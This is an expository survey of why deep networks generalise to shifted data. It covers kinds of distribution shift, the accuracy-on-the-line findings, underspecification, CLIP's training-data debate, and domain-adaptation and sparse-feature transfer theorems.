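# Out-of-distribution generalisation of deep networks: Bayesian and loss-landscape explanations

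## What out-of-distribution generalisation is and why it needs explaining

Out-of-distribution generalisation is a model's ability to give correct answers on data that differ systematically from its training set. A classifier trained on daylight photographs shows this ability if it also works on photographs taken at dusk, but not if it only works on new daylight photographs. Deep networks, the models behind current image recognition and language systems, often generalise in this way to a useful degree, although standard learning theory gives no reason to expect it. Bayesian explanations start from how probable each function is before the network has seen any data, while loss-landscape explanations start from the geometry of the solutions that training can reach.

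### Networks, loss and training

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. With its parameters fixed, the network is a function that might take an image's pixel values and return a label such as "cat". Changing the parameters usually changes the function, though many different settings give the same one. Training begins with random parameters and a set of examples with known answers. A quantity called the loss measures how far the network's outputs are from those answers. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, takes a small batch of examples, calculates which way to change each parameter to reduce the loss on that batch, changes the parameters slightly, and repeats this many thousands of times.

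One can picture the loss as the height of a landscape with one horizontal direction for each of the network's millions or billions of parameters. SGD moves downhill in this landscape. A large network has very many points where the loss is close to zero, some in narrow pits and some in broad basins. Loss-landscape explanations are based on the shape of the landscape around the point where training stops.

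The Bayesian vocabulary concerns functions. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, define the prior P(f) as the probability that a network with randomly drawn parameters computes the function f. The likelihood P(S | f) is the probability of the training answers S if f is the true function. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the probability of f once the data are in:

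P(f | S) = P(S | f) × P(f) / P(S)

If the likelihood is 1 for functions that fit every training example and 0 for all others, the posterior is the prior restricted to the functions that fit and rescaled to total one. Any two of these functions have the same relative odds as before the data arrived, so any preference between them must come from the prior.

### Kinds of shift

In-distribution data come from the same probability distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from a different one. The two distributions can differ in several ways, which a fruit-buying example can illustrate. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, introduce learning theory with a shopper who learns to predict from colour and softness whether a mango is good.

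In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs p(x) changes, but p(y | x), the distribution of the answer given the input, does not. Suppose the shopper learns to choose mangoes in spring, when most on the stall are hard, and keeps buying them in August, when most are soft. The mix of mangoes has changed, but a mango of a given colour and softness is as likely to be good as before.

Now suppose that in spring most good mangoes carried a blue sticker because the best supplier used one, and that in August a bad supplier uses the same sticker. This is correlation shift, a change in the relation between a feature and the label. The sticker is a spurious feature because it predicted the label during training but does not do so reliably elsewhere. If the stall instead starts to sell a red-skinned variety that the shopper has never seen, that is diversity shift, where the new inputs include kinds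 that were rare or absent in training.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, turned correlation shift and diversity shift into measurable quantities. They assume that one labelling rule holds in both settings and that it uses only some features of the input. An aeroplane is an aeroplane whatever its colour, and whether it is flying or parked. Among the remaining features, z, some values occur in only one of the two settings and others occur in both. Write p for probabilities in training and q for probabilities in use. Then

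diversity shift = ½ ∫ |p(z) − q(z)| dz, over values that occur in only one setting;

correlation shift = ½ ∫ √(p(z) q(z)) Σ |p(y | z) − q(y | z)| dz, over values that occur in both, with the sum running over the labels y.

Both numbers lie between 0 and 1. The square root gives little weight to features that rarely appear. To estimate the two numbers on real data, Ye and colleagues trained a network to tell the two settings apart and measured the shift in the features it used. For most of the OOD test sets they examined, at least one of the numbers was close to zero. Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in red or green, shows almost purely correlation shift, because colour is correlated with the label in training and the correlation reverses at test time. They also found considerable correlation shift between the photograph collection ImageNet and its later replica ImageNet-V2, which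 look practically the same to a person.

These categories overlap. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) treats diversity shift as a generalisation of covariate shift, and attributes correlation shift to a hidden variable that affects both a feature and the label. If a single rule labels every input in both settings, even a correlation shift is a covariate shift at the level of whole inputs. The shape of the digit still determines the label, and only the mix of shapes and colours has changed. A network that relies on colour will fail even though the correct labels have not changed.

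### What classical learning theory assumes

Learning theory of the 1970s and 1980s explains one kind of generalisation. Its central measure is the VC dimension of a class of functions, which is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of labels. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) restates the classic result. If a class of VC dimension d contains the true function, and the learner is given at least C × (d/ε) × log(1/(δε)) training examples, where C is a constant, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class that fits all the examples errs on at most a fraction ε of new examples. The guarantee therefore holds whichever of these functions the learner returns.

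The theorem is not useful for deep networks, for two reasons. The first is the size of the class. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced the training labels of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten categories, with random ones. A network with about 1.65 million parameters, many times the number of training images, fitted the random labels perfectly but scored 9.78 per cent on test images, no better than guessing. With the true labels, and without the usual extra measures against overfitting, the same network again fitted the training set perfectly but scored 85.75 per cent on the test images. On ImageNet, a larger network fitted 95.20 per cent of about a million random labels from a thousand categories. Classes this flexible have such a high VC dimension that the bound is too loose to be informative. Rademacher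 complexity, a related measure, doesn't give a useful bound either, because it measures how well a class can match random labels and is close to its maximum here.

Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that the random-label experiment is also evidence against the reply that SGD may reach only a much smaller class of functions than the network could compute. In that experiment, the same training procedure, with its settings unchanged, reached functions that memorise noise. This does not imply that large networks should generalise badly, because the theorem gives only a sufficient condition for guaranteeing good generalisation.

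The other problem is more basic, and a smaller network would not fix it. The ε in the theorem is an error rate on new examples from the same distribution as the training examples. Sterkenburg and colleagues call this a substantial "uniformity of nature" assumption, but say it is not at issue in the overfitting puzzle they study. OOD generalisation is hard to explain precisely because this assumption fails. Zhao's (2026) monograph on deep learning theory, *From Approximation to Emergence*, likewise lists distribution shift among the questions that the classical topics of approximation, optimisation and generalisation cannot settle alone.

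### Counting the functions that fit

Even in a small problem, the training data can leave many functions possible. Mingard and colleagues study networks that learn Boolean functions of seven inputs, where the inputs and output are each 0 or 1. There are 2^7 = 128 possible combinations of input values, and a function assigns 0 or 1 to each combination, so there are 2^128 functions, or about 3 × 10^38.

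Suppose a learner has seen the right output for 100 of the 128 rows. A function that fits must match those 100 outputs but can output anything on the other 28 rows, so 2^28 functions fit, or 268,435,456. On any unseen row, exactly half of these functions output 1 and half output 0. Only one is right on all 28 unseen rows, and only about one in 11,000 is right on 24 or more. A learner that picked among them at random would, on average, get half the unseen rows right. Mingard and colleagues confirmed this for a training set of 64 rows, where about 2 × 10^19 functions fit and an unbiased learner performed at chance on the other 64.

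The arithmetic so far is the same with or without a shift. If the 28 unseen rows are a random selection, the problem is ordinary generalisation, and the classical theorem would apply again if we restricted the network to a small class of functions. But suppose the seventh input was 0 in every training row and is 1 in every row the network meets afterwards. Then even a tiny class can contain two functions that agree on every training row but disagree on every later one, and adding more training rows with the seventh input at 0 will never distinguish them.

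### The red pixel

Aaronson, Lee and Li illustrate this situation with a network that learns to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs. In every training image the top-left pixel happens to be red, but the network then receives a photograph in which that pixel is yellow. Let x be 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog, and let y be 0 for a red pixel and 1 for a yellow one. The intended function is x, but x XOR y, which is 1 when exactly one of x and y is 1, fits the training data equally well because the two functions are identical when y is 0. When y is 1, x XOR y labels every cat a dog and every dog a cat.

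Nobody expects a working image classifier to do this, and that is why the example is useful. Aaronson and colleagues point out that the rival function is nearly as easy for a network to represent as the intended one, so a lack of capacity cannot be what rules it out. Nor is the shift a small one by the measure in *OoD-Bench*. A pixel that is always red in training and always yellow in use gives a diversity shift of 1, the maximum. The measured size of a shift is therefore a poor guide to how much harm it does, since that depends on whether the learned function uses the feature that moved. (Aaronson and colleagues go on to prove a transfer theorem for functions that depend on few features.)

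Philosophers have known the puzzle since *A Query on Confirmation* (Goodman, 1946), which imagines drawing a red marble from a bowl on each of the ninety-nine days up to VE day. The draws fit "red", but they fit equally well a predicate that means red up to VE day and non-red afterwards, and the two give opposite predictions for the next marble. In the better-known version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) sets out, a thing is "grue" if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald found to be green so far is also grue. Whether "green" is simpler than "grue" depends on the language, because in a language that had "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" as basic words, the definition of "green" would need a date. Goodman's answer was that people project, or extend to new cases, the predicates they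 have a record of projecting. The pixel corresponds to the date and the way a network's parameters encode functions corresponds to the language, so under another encoding x XOR y would be the natural choice.

### From the puzzle to trained networks

The ambiguity also appears in trained networks. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, trained a small language model on strings of a's followed by the same number of b's. Such strings obey two rules: the counts match, and no a follows a b. The researchers then gave the model openings such as "abaa", which break the ordering rule and so never occur in training, and checked whether its continuations still made the counts match. Averaged over 20 training runs, 43.7 per cent did, against zero before training. They also trained two models with an extra term in the loss, which pushed one towards matching counts on such openings and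 the other away from it. All three models reached the same minimal test loss on ordinary strings but behaved very differently on the rule-breaking openings. Both extremes are therefore possible at the same ordinary test loss, although the experiment does not show how often training without the extra term would reach either.

Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* that infinitely many data-generating processes agree, within any fixed tolerance, on the range of data seen in training but diverge without limit beyond it, and that no criterion using only in-distribution data can reliably distinguish them. A high score on held-out examples from the training source is therefore evidence of how a deployed model will perform on more examples from that source, but predicting its performance on other data requires an additional assumption about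 the network or the world.

An explanation of OOD generalisation has to supply that assumption and answer two questions. First, which of the many functions that fit the training data does training select? This question is about the learner, and explanations based on the prior over functions or the shape of the loss landscape try to answer it. Second, does the selected function rely on things that persist in the new data? The answer depends on the world as well as the learner. Even if training favours simple functions, one still has to show that the simple function is the right one. "Buy the ones with the blue sticker" is about as simple as a rule for choosing mangoes can be, but in August it selects bad mangoes. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects the simplicity of an individual function to good prediction.

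## How well deep networks do on shifted data

Learning theory does not rule out a network that is nearly perfect on its training distribution and useless on every other, so how often this happens has to be measured. In an influential study, *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and compared each model's score on held-out data from its training source with its score on shifted data.

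### The straight line

The models ranged from logistic regression and nearest-neighbour methods to convolutional networks, which slide small filters over an image, and vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and relate them to one another. Miller and colleagues plotted each model as a dot, with in-distribution accuracy on the horizontal axis and OOD accuracy on the vertical. They rescaled both axes with the probit function Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which stretches the scale near 0 and 100 per cent. On most of the shifts they tried, the dots lay close to a straight line. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that the line accounts for.

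| Training data | What changed in the test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | New images, collected in the same way (CIFAR-10.2) | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | New images, collected in the same way (ImageNet-V2) | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | Images from another benchmark (STL-10) | 456 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Later years, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
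| Rendered household objects | Lighting and texture | 39 | 0.975 |
| Wildlife photographs | New camera locations, networks pretrained on ImageNet | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs | New camera locations, networks trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

On the remade versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the lines run below the diagonal on which the two accuracies would be equal. Accuracy therefore falls on the remade data, but one can predict the size of the drop from the in-distribution accuracy. When Miller and colleagues changed a network's size, training time or number of training examples, it moved along the line.

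Nearest-neighbour classifiers and other classical methods follow the same line as deep networks, so the line cannot be evidence for a preference that only deep networks have. A theory of deep networks still has to explain how they reach such high accuracy.

Miller and colleagues offer a small mathematical model of why a line should appear at all. Let the inputs of two classes form round Gaussian clouds in d dimensions, centred at μ and −μ, with spread σ. The shift moves the first centre to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, moves the second to the opposite point, and changes the spread to γσ. Take any linear classifier whose choice did not depend on Δ. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

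| Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) − (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy) | ≤ (β/γσ) × √(2 log(2/δ) / d).

The right-hand side shrinks as d grows, because in many dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to the directions the classifier uses. All such classifiers therefore approach the same line, with slope α/γ. The argument's weak point is its assumption that the shift is unrelated to the features a model relies on. If an adversary who knows the models chooses Δ, the relation can be far from linear.

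### Effective robustness

If a better in-distribution score already brings a better OOD score, a high OOD score alone doesn't show that a model copes unusually well with shift. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, had dealt with this a year earlier by defining effective robustness, the height of a model above the line:

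ρ(f) = OOD accuracy of f − β(in-distribution accuracy of f),

where β(x) is the OOD accuracy that the line predicts for an ordinary model with in-distribution accuracy x. They illustrate the need for it with two invented models. One drops from 80 to 75 per cent under a shift and the other from 90 to 76. The second is still the more accurate on shifted data, but it has lost 14 points to the other's 5.

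"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. Of these models, 86 used some method meant to make them robust, such as training on distorted images. Robustness to artificial distortions often carried over little, or not at all, to unmodified photographs from new sources. Only training on larger and more varied data helped on several natural shifts, and the gains were modest. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet categories scored 2.1 percentage points higher on shifted data than its accuracy on the standard test set predicted, and several trained on a billion Instagram images scored 1.5 points higher than predicted. Of two networks trained on the same 300 million Google images, one scored 1.1 points above its predicted accuracy and the other 0.23 points below.

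A model can also rise above the line without becoming more accurate on shifted data. On a test with neighbouring video frames, networks trained to resist adversarial examples (images altered slightly to fool a classifier) were on average 6.7 points above the line. But their accuracy on that test was on average 8.5 points lower than that of comparable networks without this training.

### How far accuracy falls

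How far accuracy falls depends heavily on the shift. In *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ho, Vo and colleagues (2025) built the OoD-ViT-NAS benchmark by testing 3,000 vision transformers on eight shifted variants of ImageNet. One of these networks scores 81.5 per cent on ordinary ImageNet, 71.7 per cent with light artificial fog and 60.9 per cent with heavy fog. It scores 33.0 per cent on black-and-white sketches of the same categories, 31.5 per cent on paintings, cartoons and other renditions, and 13.6 per cent on ImageNet-A. The last figure needs care because the makers of ImageNet-A kept only photographs that an earlier network had misclassified, but it is still far above the 0.5 per cent expected from guessing among the dataset's 200 categories.

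Comparing networks with people helps to check whether shifted images are simply harder. Taori and colleagues cite an experiment in which people did about equally well on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, so harder images do not explain the networks' drop in accuracy there. The comparison is closer on distorted images. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) ranked 65 kinds and degrees of distortion by how much they lowered human accuracy. Networks typically beat people on images that the distortion had barely affected, but people often did better under heavy blur.

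Even a change of patient can be a shift that matters in practice. In *Anatomy of a Failure*, Oh, Kwark and colleagues (2026) trained networks to find tumours in prostate tissue and tested them on new patients. With conventionally stained slides, accuracy fell from 90.1 per cent on the training images to 83.9 per cent on the new patients. With infrared images of the same tissue, which carry more chemical information, it fell from 87.6 to 76.4 per cent. Part of each drop is overfitting, since the higher figure comes from images used in training. But the infrared networks did worse on the new patients despite their richer input. They also did almost as well when Oh and colleagues removed all spatial detail, so they had evidently learned little from the tissue's structure.

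Ho and colleagues also question whether in-distribution accuracy is a good guide to accuracy on shifted data. Their architectures differed by only 1.4 points on ordinary ImageNet, averaged over three groups of networks, but by 3.8 points on the shifted sets and by 11.85 on one of them. The rank correlation between the two accuracies was "not very high", and the best architectures for ordinary ImageNet at a given size were generally not the best under shift. The 3,000 networks share the parameters of three large parent networks, so they are not 3,000 independent training runs. The apparent conflict with the straight line comes partly from the range of models compared. Miller and colleagues compared models that ranged from poor to excellent, and a deviation of a few points hardly shows over so wide a range. Among networks that are all about equally good, the same deviation makes up most of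 the difference in shifted accuracy. The narrow comparison is the relevant one for someone choosing between two leading models.

The length of the vector that represents each image patch stood out among the design choices. In a separate test with newly trained networks, Ho and colleagues increased it from 768 to 840 numbers in a standard vision transformer, and accuracy on renditions rose from 41.6 to 48.3 per cent. Adding four layers instead lowered accuracy to 37.8 per cent.

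### Same score, different behaviour

The straight line had exceptions from the beginning. When Miller and colleagues added plain Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 images, R² was only 0.44, though it rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the images. The starkest exception was Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images for detecting breast cancer metastases, where the test images come from a hospital not seen in training. Among models with 95 per cent accuracy on the training hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50 per cent, which is chance level, to 95 per cent. The spread remained large when each model was averaged over ten training runs. Heavy data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images) narrowed the spread but still left it large.

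In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution but behave differently in use. Changing only the random seed, which fixes the initial parameters and the order of the training examples, can be enough to produce such models. They found underspecification in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and genomics.

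*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) compared ten networks on Camelyon17 that shared an architecture and differed only in the seed of their original training. They had similar in-distribution accuracy but differed in accuracy at the new hospital. The paper cites a similar earlier result by McCoy and colleagues for BERT, a 2018 language model, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Copies with different seeds scored alike on the standard test but very differently on HANS, a test set built to catch models that rely on word overlap.

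Real networks show the same ambiguity as the red pixel example, which constrains both the Bayesian and the loss-landscape explanations. Even if training favours functions with a high prior probability, or solutions in wide basins, that preference is too weak to determine how a network trained on Camelyon17 behaves at a new hospital. Two runs of the same training procedure can produce functions that disagree there. A satisfactory theory would have to predict the spread between runs as well as the typical result.

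### When better means worse

Underspecification makes the in-distribution score uninformative, and Teney and colleagues showed that the score can also be misleading. They retrained the last layer of each of their ten networks with ten seeds and for one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 classifiers. For nearly every network, longer training raised in-distribution accuracy slightly and lowered accuracy at the new hospital. The downward trend was obvious in a second batch of classifiers, trained with an extra loss term that pushed them to use different features from one another. Teney and colleagues also found inverse relations of varying strength between the two accuracies on four of five further datasets.

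Teney and colleagues attribute the trade-off between in-distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy to misspecification. A spurious feature can make the two accuracies conflict, so training that improves one must at some point reduce the other. Earlier surveys had reported no such trade-off, and Teney and colleagues could reproduce that result from their own data by keeping only the classifiers trained for ten epochs and putting all ten networks on one plot. The downward trends were no longer visible, and the points formed a vertical band, the usual sign of underspecification.

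Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, identified conditions that together produce the reversal. They trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region was correlated with the label, and gave each training image a wrong label with probability one half. Among networks that fitted every label, including the wrong ones, those with higher in-distribution accuracy tended to have lower OOD accuracy. With clean labels the relation was positive, so the spurious correlation alone was not enough to cause the reversal. The relation was also positive, though weaker, when training on the noisy labels stopped before the networks had memorised them.

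Their explanation runs through nuisance features, which have no bearing on the task. To fit a wrong label, a network has to use some peculiarity of that one example, and each such peculiarity adds to the features on which its output depends. Within the training distribution this may do little harm, but a shift can move all of them at once. For a linear classifier that uses k nuisance features, Sanyal and colleagues prove that a positive example it classifies correctly will flip under the shift with probability at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

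Γ = k × (τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²).

Here τ and M are the smallest and largest weights on the nuisance features, γ measures how strongly the average shift opposes those weights, σ is the spread of the shift, and C is the highest score that the classifier gives to any positive example. The result requires C to be at most kτγ, so that the shift's combined effect across the nuisance features can outweigh that score. With the other quantities fixed, the bound on the error approaches one as k grows. More data may not help, because at a constant rate of label noise a larger training set contains more wrong labels to memorise. In the paper's simulations with label noise, larger training sets raised in-distribution accuracy and lowered OOD accuracy.

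The linear relation between in-distribution and OOD accuracy may hold for a test set as a whole but fail for much of the data in it. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models on four collections of chest X-rays to detect whether an image showed a medical finding, and tested them on a fifth collection. Across models, the correlation between in-distribution and OOD accuracy was 0.86. They then searched for the subset of test images on which the correlation was lowest. On a subset of 55,000 images, 77 per cent of the total, it was −0.60, so models with higher in-distribution accuracy tended to do worse on these images.

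A search through 71,433 images might find an unfavourable subset whatever the models had learned. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore chose the subset with one group of models and measured the correlation on another, in one test with entirely different architectures. The correlation was still negative. General difficulty is not the cause, because the most often misclassified images showed almost no correlation, and random subsets kept the positive one. The share of a test set that shows a clearly negative correlation varies widely. It was about 6 per cent when models trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons had to recognise objects in sketches, and about half for a classifier of toxic online comments.

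A high R² can also be an artefact of broken models. Mattioli, Ait-Hadichou and colleagues (2025), in *Data Curation Matters*, examined 4,615 model configurations that predict from US census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, with training and test data from different states. They used language models to turn each person's record into a vector of numbers, and many classifiers trained on these vectors gave the same answer for everyone. The accuracy of such a classifier is the share of that answer in each state, so all of them land on one point of the plot, and this cluster can produce a convincing line that has nothing to do with generalisation.

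### Special-purpose methods against ordinary training

If ordinary training picks up features that fail on shifted data, a better training method might avoid them. Researchers have commonly compared such methods on two collections of tests. DomainBed, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz published in 2020, trains a model on several kinds of data and tests it on a kind it has not seen. For example, a model trained on photographs and paintings is tested on sketches, or a model trained on wildlife photographs from some camera locations is tested on photographs from a new one. WILDS, which Koh and colleagues published in 2021, uses shifts that arise in real applications and includes the tissue, satellite and wildlife data already described.

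The baseline is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which is ordinary training to lower the average loss on all the training data. Alternatives include invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in every training environment, and distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which lowers the loss on the worst mixture of data within some range. According to a summary of the literature by Salaudeen and colleagues, several studies have found that none of the alternatives consistently beats ERM on the two collections, though averaging a network's parameters over the course of training has raised scores on DomainBed.

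Teney and colleagues point out that researchers commonly select the final version of each model by its in-distribution score. When higher in-distribution scores go with lower scores under shift, this practice discards the models that would have done best on shifted data, so the reported results don't prove that no better models exist.

The reported gains from newer methods are uneven. *From Attribution to Action* (2025) uses four photograph collections from DomainBed to compare ERM with ALIGN, a method that trains a network's predictions and its explanations of them together. ALIGN was more accurate in five of six pairings of a training collection with a test collection. Its largest gain was from 90.0 to 96.6 per cent, while in the sixth pairing accuracy fell from 59.4 to 56.9 per cent. Accuracy varied far more with the test data than with the method. A network trained by ERM on one collection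 scored 98.3 per cent on the second, 73.0 on the third and 59.4 on the fourth.

*Robust Satisficing Ensemble* (2026) compares several methods of combining models as the shift grows in steps from zero to its full size. ERM drops from 78.5 to 67.1 per cent, and IRM does no better, dropping from 78.6 to 66.7. DRO drops from 77.5 to 69.9. The method named in the title drops from 77.6 to 72.0, so it is about one point worse than ERM without a shift and about five points better under the largest one. This is a real improvement on this task, and it shows that robustness can require only a small loss on unshifted data. It does not overturn the older finding, which concerned consistency across many kinds of shift.

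### Has CLIP seen the test before?

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from 400 million images and their captions, collected from the web. It can sort images into categories that the user describes in words, with no further training, which is called zero-shot classification. On many shifted versions of ImageNet, it worked far better this way than networks trained on ImageNet alone. People disagreed about what the result meant, since a training set that large surely contains sketches, cartoons and badly lit photographs.

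Alec Radford, who led the work on CLIP, describes its approach to OOD generalisation as one that "tries to dodge the problem altogether" rather than solve it, in the talk abstract *Some Thoughts on Generalization, Robustness, and their application with CLIP* (2021). On this view, with enough varied data, inputs that would once have been OOD will have at least some relevant training examples, so the model needs no special ability to generalise beyond its data.

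Early measurements fit this modest reading. On CIFAR-10 and its remade test set, Miller and colleagues found CLIP slightly above the line. Networks trained on ImageNet and applied to both sets without further training were higher still. Fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 returned ImageNet-pretrained networks to the line. Part of the advantage therefore comes from the plot itself, because neither test set is in-distribution in the usual sense for a zero-shot model, so the model has no in-distribution advantage to lose.

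Two experiments removed training data to test whether CLIP does well on shifted data because it was trained on similar images. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues started with LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. They deleted images that closely resembled those in the shifted test sets, until the closest remaining matches were no closer than ImageNet's own training images are. A CLIP model trained on the rest lost accuracy on some tests but remained strong overall, so near-copies of the test images cannot be the main explanation. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), by largely the same group, describes an experiment that removed whole styles. CLIP models trained only on natural photographs did much worse on renditions, and the researchers concluded that a significant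 part of CLIP's performance comes from training on examples of the right style.

The results are compatible. Deleting the sketches most similar to the test sketches leaves many others in the training data, and a model trained on those can recognise new sketches because it is generalising within a style it has seen in training. A model trained without any sketches loses much of the advantage.

The dispute is harder to settle for newer vision-language models, which answer questions about images, because their developers rarely disclose the training data. When Salaudeen and colleagues tested such models on their difficult subsets, the inverse relation disappeared, with correlations between 0.62 and 1.00. They decline to call the models robust, because both the familiar and the unfamiliar images might be new to these models, or both might have been in their training data.

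Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *OODBench*, try to avoid the problem by defining OOD by content. Their 40,000 yes-or-no questions concern common objects that have little to do with the rest of the scene or that appear in an unusual form. All ten models they tested did notably worse on these than on ordinary images. Some drop was likely, because Lin and colleagues used other image-and-text models to select items with a weak match between object and image. Still, the result shows that models familiar with a category can fail to recognise unusual members of it.

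### Language models and known training data

Tests of generalisation on text also mean little unless one knows what the model was trained on, and outsiders don't know this for commercial language models. Some researchers therefore train small models from scratch on data they made themselves. Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* to study models that write out intermediate steps before answering. They trained their models to transform short strings of letters, for example by replacing each letter with the one thirteen places later in the alphabet, or by moving every letter one position along the string.

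The models were right every time on new strings that called for familiar sequences of operations. When the test combined familiar operations in a sequence absent from training, the share of fully correct outputs fell from 100 per cent to almost nothing, although the models often wrote plausible intermediate steps. They also failed on strings longer or shorter than those in training, and changes to the wording of the prompt lowered accuracy. A little further training on examples of the new kind recovered much of the lost accuracy, which suggests that the models had the capacity for the task but lacked the data. Nothing in the test could have leaked into training, but the models were thousands of times smaller than those in use and were trained only on letter puzzles. A large model has seen many more combinations of skills, so far fewer would be new to it.

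In 2026 AI systems solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Their training data cannot have contained the solutions, so the systems did not retrieve them from memory. Without access to that data, it is hard to measure how much the individual steps differed from published arguments.

The proofs are also weak evidence about reliability under shift, because a system can fail a thousand times and still solve a problem if its next proof passes the check. A classifier at a new hospital gets one attempt per patient, often with no quick way to find out whether it was right. Its reliability is the share of those attempts that succeed. A list of solved problems omits the failures needed to calculate such a share.

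## Conditions under which transfer to new data can be proved

The classical theorem applies only to new examples from the training distribution. Extending it to a new distribution requires an assumption about how that distribution relates to the training distribution. The older theorems that do this compare the two distributions using every function the learner could have returned, while a newer one compares them using only the features that the returned function uses.

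### The bound of Ben-David and colleagues

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, call the training distribution the source and the distribution in use the target. Let H be a class of functions, and write ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) for the error rates of a function h on the source and the target. Then, for every h in H,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + D + λ.

The joint error λ is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single function in H achieves. The divergence D depends on pairs of functions. Take two functions in H and compare how often they disagree on source inputs with how often they disagree on target inputs. D is the largest gap that any pair produces. (In the paper it appears as half of the "HΔH-divergence".)

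Let h* be the function that achieves λ. On the target, h can err only where h* errs or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate is at most D higher on the target than on the source. On the source, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). Adding these terms gives the bound.

The λ term is needed because similar inputs do not guarantee similar answers. If the August customers like sour mangoes and the spring customers liked sweet ones, no rule will suit both, even if D is zero. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) also stresses this point. Measuring λ requires labels from the target, but D can be estimated from unlabelled inputs by training a classifier to tell source from target. The more accurate the classifier, the larger D is.

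### Why the bound is usually uninformative

In the red-pixel example, suppose H contains both the intended function x and the alternative x XOR y. They agree on every training image and disagree on every new one, so D is 1. The bound then allows an error rate of 100 per cent for whichever function the learner returns, although only one irrelevant pixel has changed. The bound has to be this loose because it covers every function in H, and x XOR y mislabels every new image. It is therefore just as loose for a learner that returns x, even though x labels them all correctly.

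Estimating D from samples loosens the bound further. For a class of VC dimension d and m′ unlabelled examples from each distribution, Ben-David and colleagues add

4 × √((2d log(2m′) + log(2/δ)) / m′).

With a VC dimension of d = 1,000 and a million examples from each distribution, this correction alone is about 0.68, and deep networks have far higher VC dimensions.

Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, tested such bounds in practice. Of the 25 they tabulated, 22 contain a term that cannot be estimated without target labels, even under favourable assumptions. They then computed four bounds for networks that classify digits and X-rays, in settings where the labelling rule stayed the same and every target input could also occur in training. All four exceeded 1, the highest possible error rate,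 and so were uninformative. Some became informative when they trained the network briefly on part of the data, centred the prior (a distribution over the network's parameters) on the result, and evaluated the bound on the rest. The tightest bound without unmeasurable terms weighted each training example by how common such examples are in the target distribution relative to the training distribution, which is possible only if the two overlap.

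### A theorem for sparse functions

Aaronson and colleagues also require overlap, but only on the features that matter. They call a function k-sparse if its output depends on at most k of the n input features. Write Feat(f) for the features that the true rule f uses and Feat(h) for those that the learned function h uses. Let d be the VC dimension of the permitted functions of k features. Their theorem requires

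m ≥ C × ((d + k log n) / ε) × log(1/(δε))

training examples, where C is a constant. If the true rule is k-sparse, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every permitted k-sparse function that fits all the examples errs on at most a fraction ε of inputs. This holds on the training distribution and on every other distribution that gives the features in Feat(f) and Feat(h) the same joint distribution. All other features can change in any way.

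The proof has three steps.

1. There are at most n^k ways to choose k features out of n, and each choice gives a class of VC dimension at most d. Aaronson and colleagues show that a union of M such classes has VC dimension at most 4d + 10 ln M, so searching over all the choices adds at most 10k ln n.
2. The classical theorem, applied to this union, limits the disagreement between h and f on the training distribution to ε.
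3. Whether h and f disagree on an input depends only on the features that at least one of them uses. If those features keep their joint distribution, the probability of disagreement stays the same.

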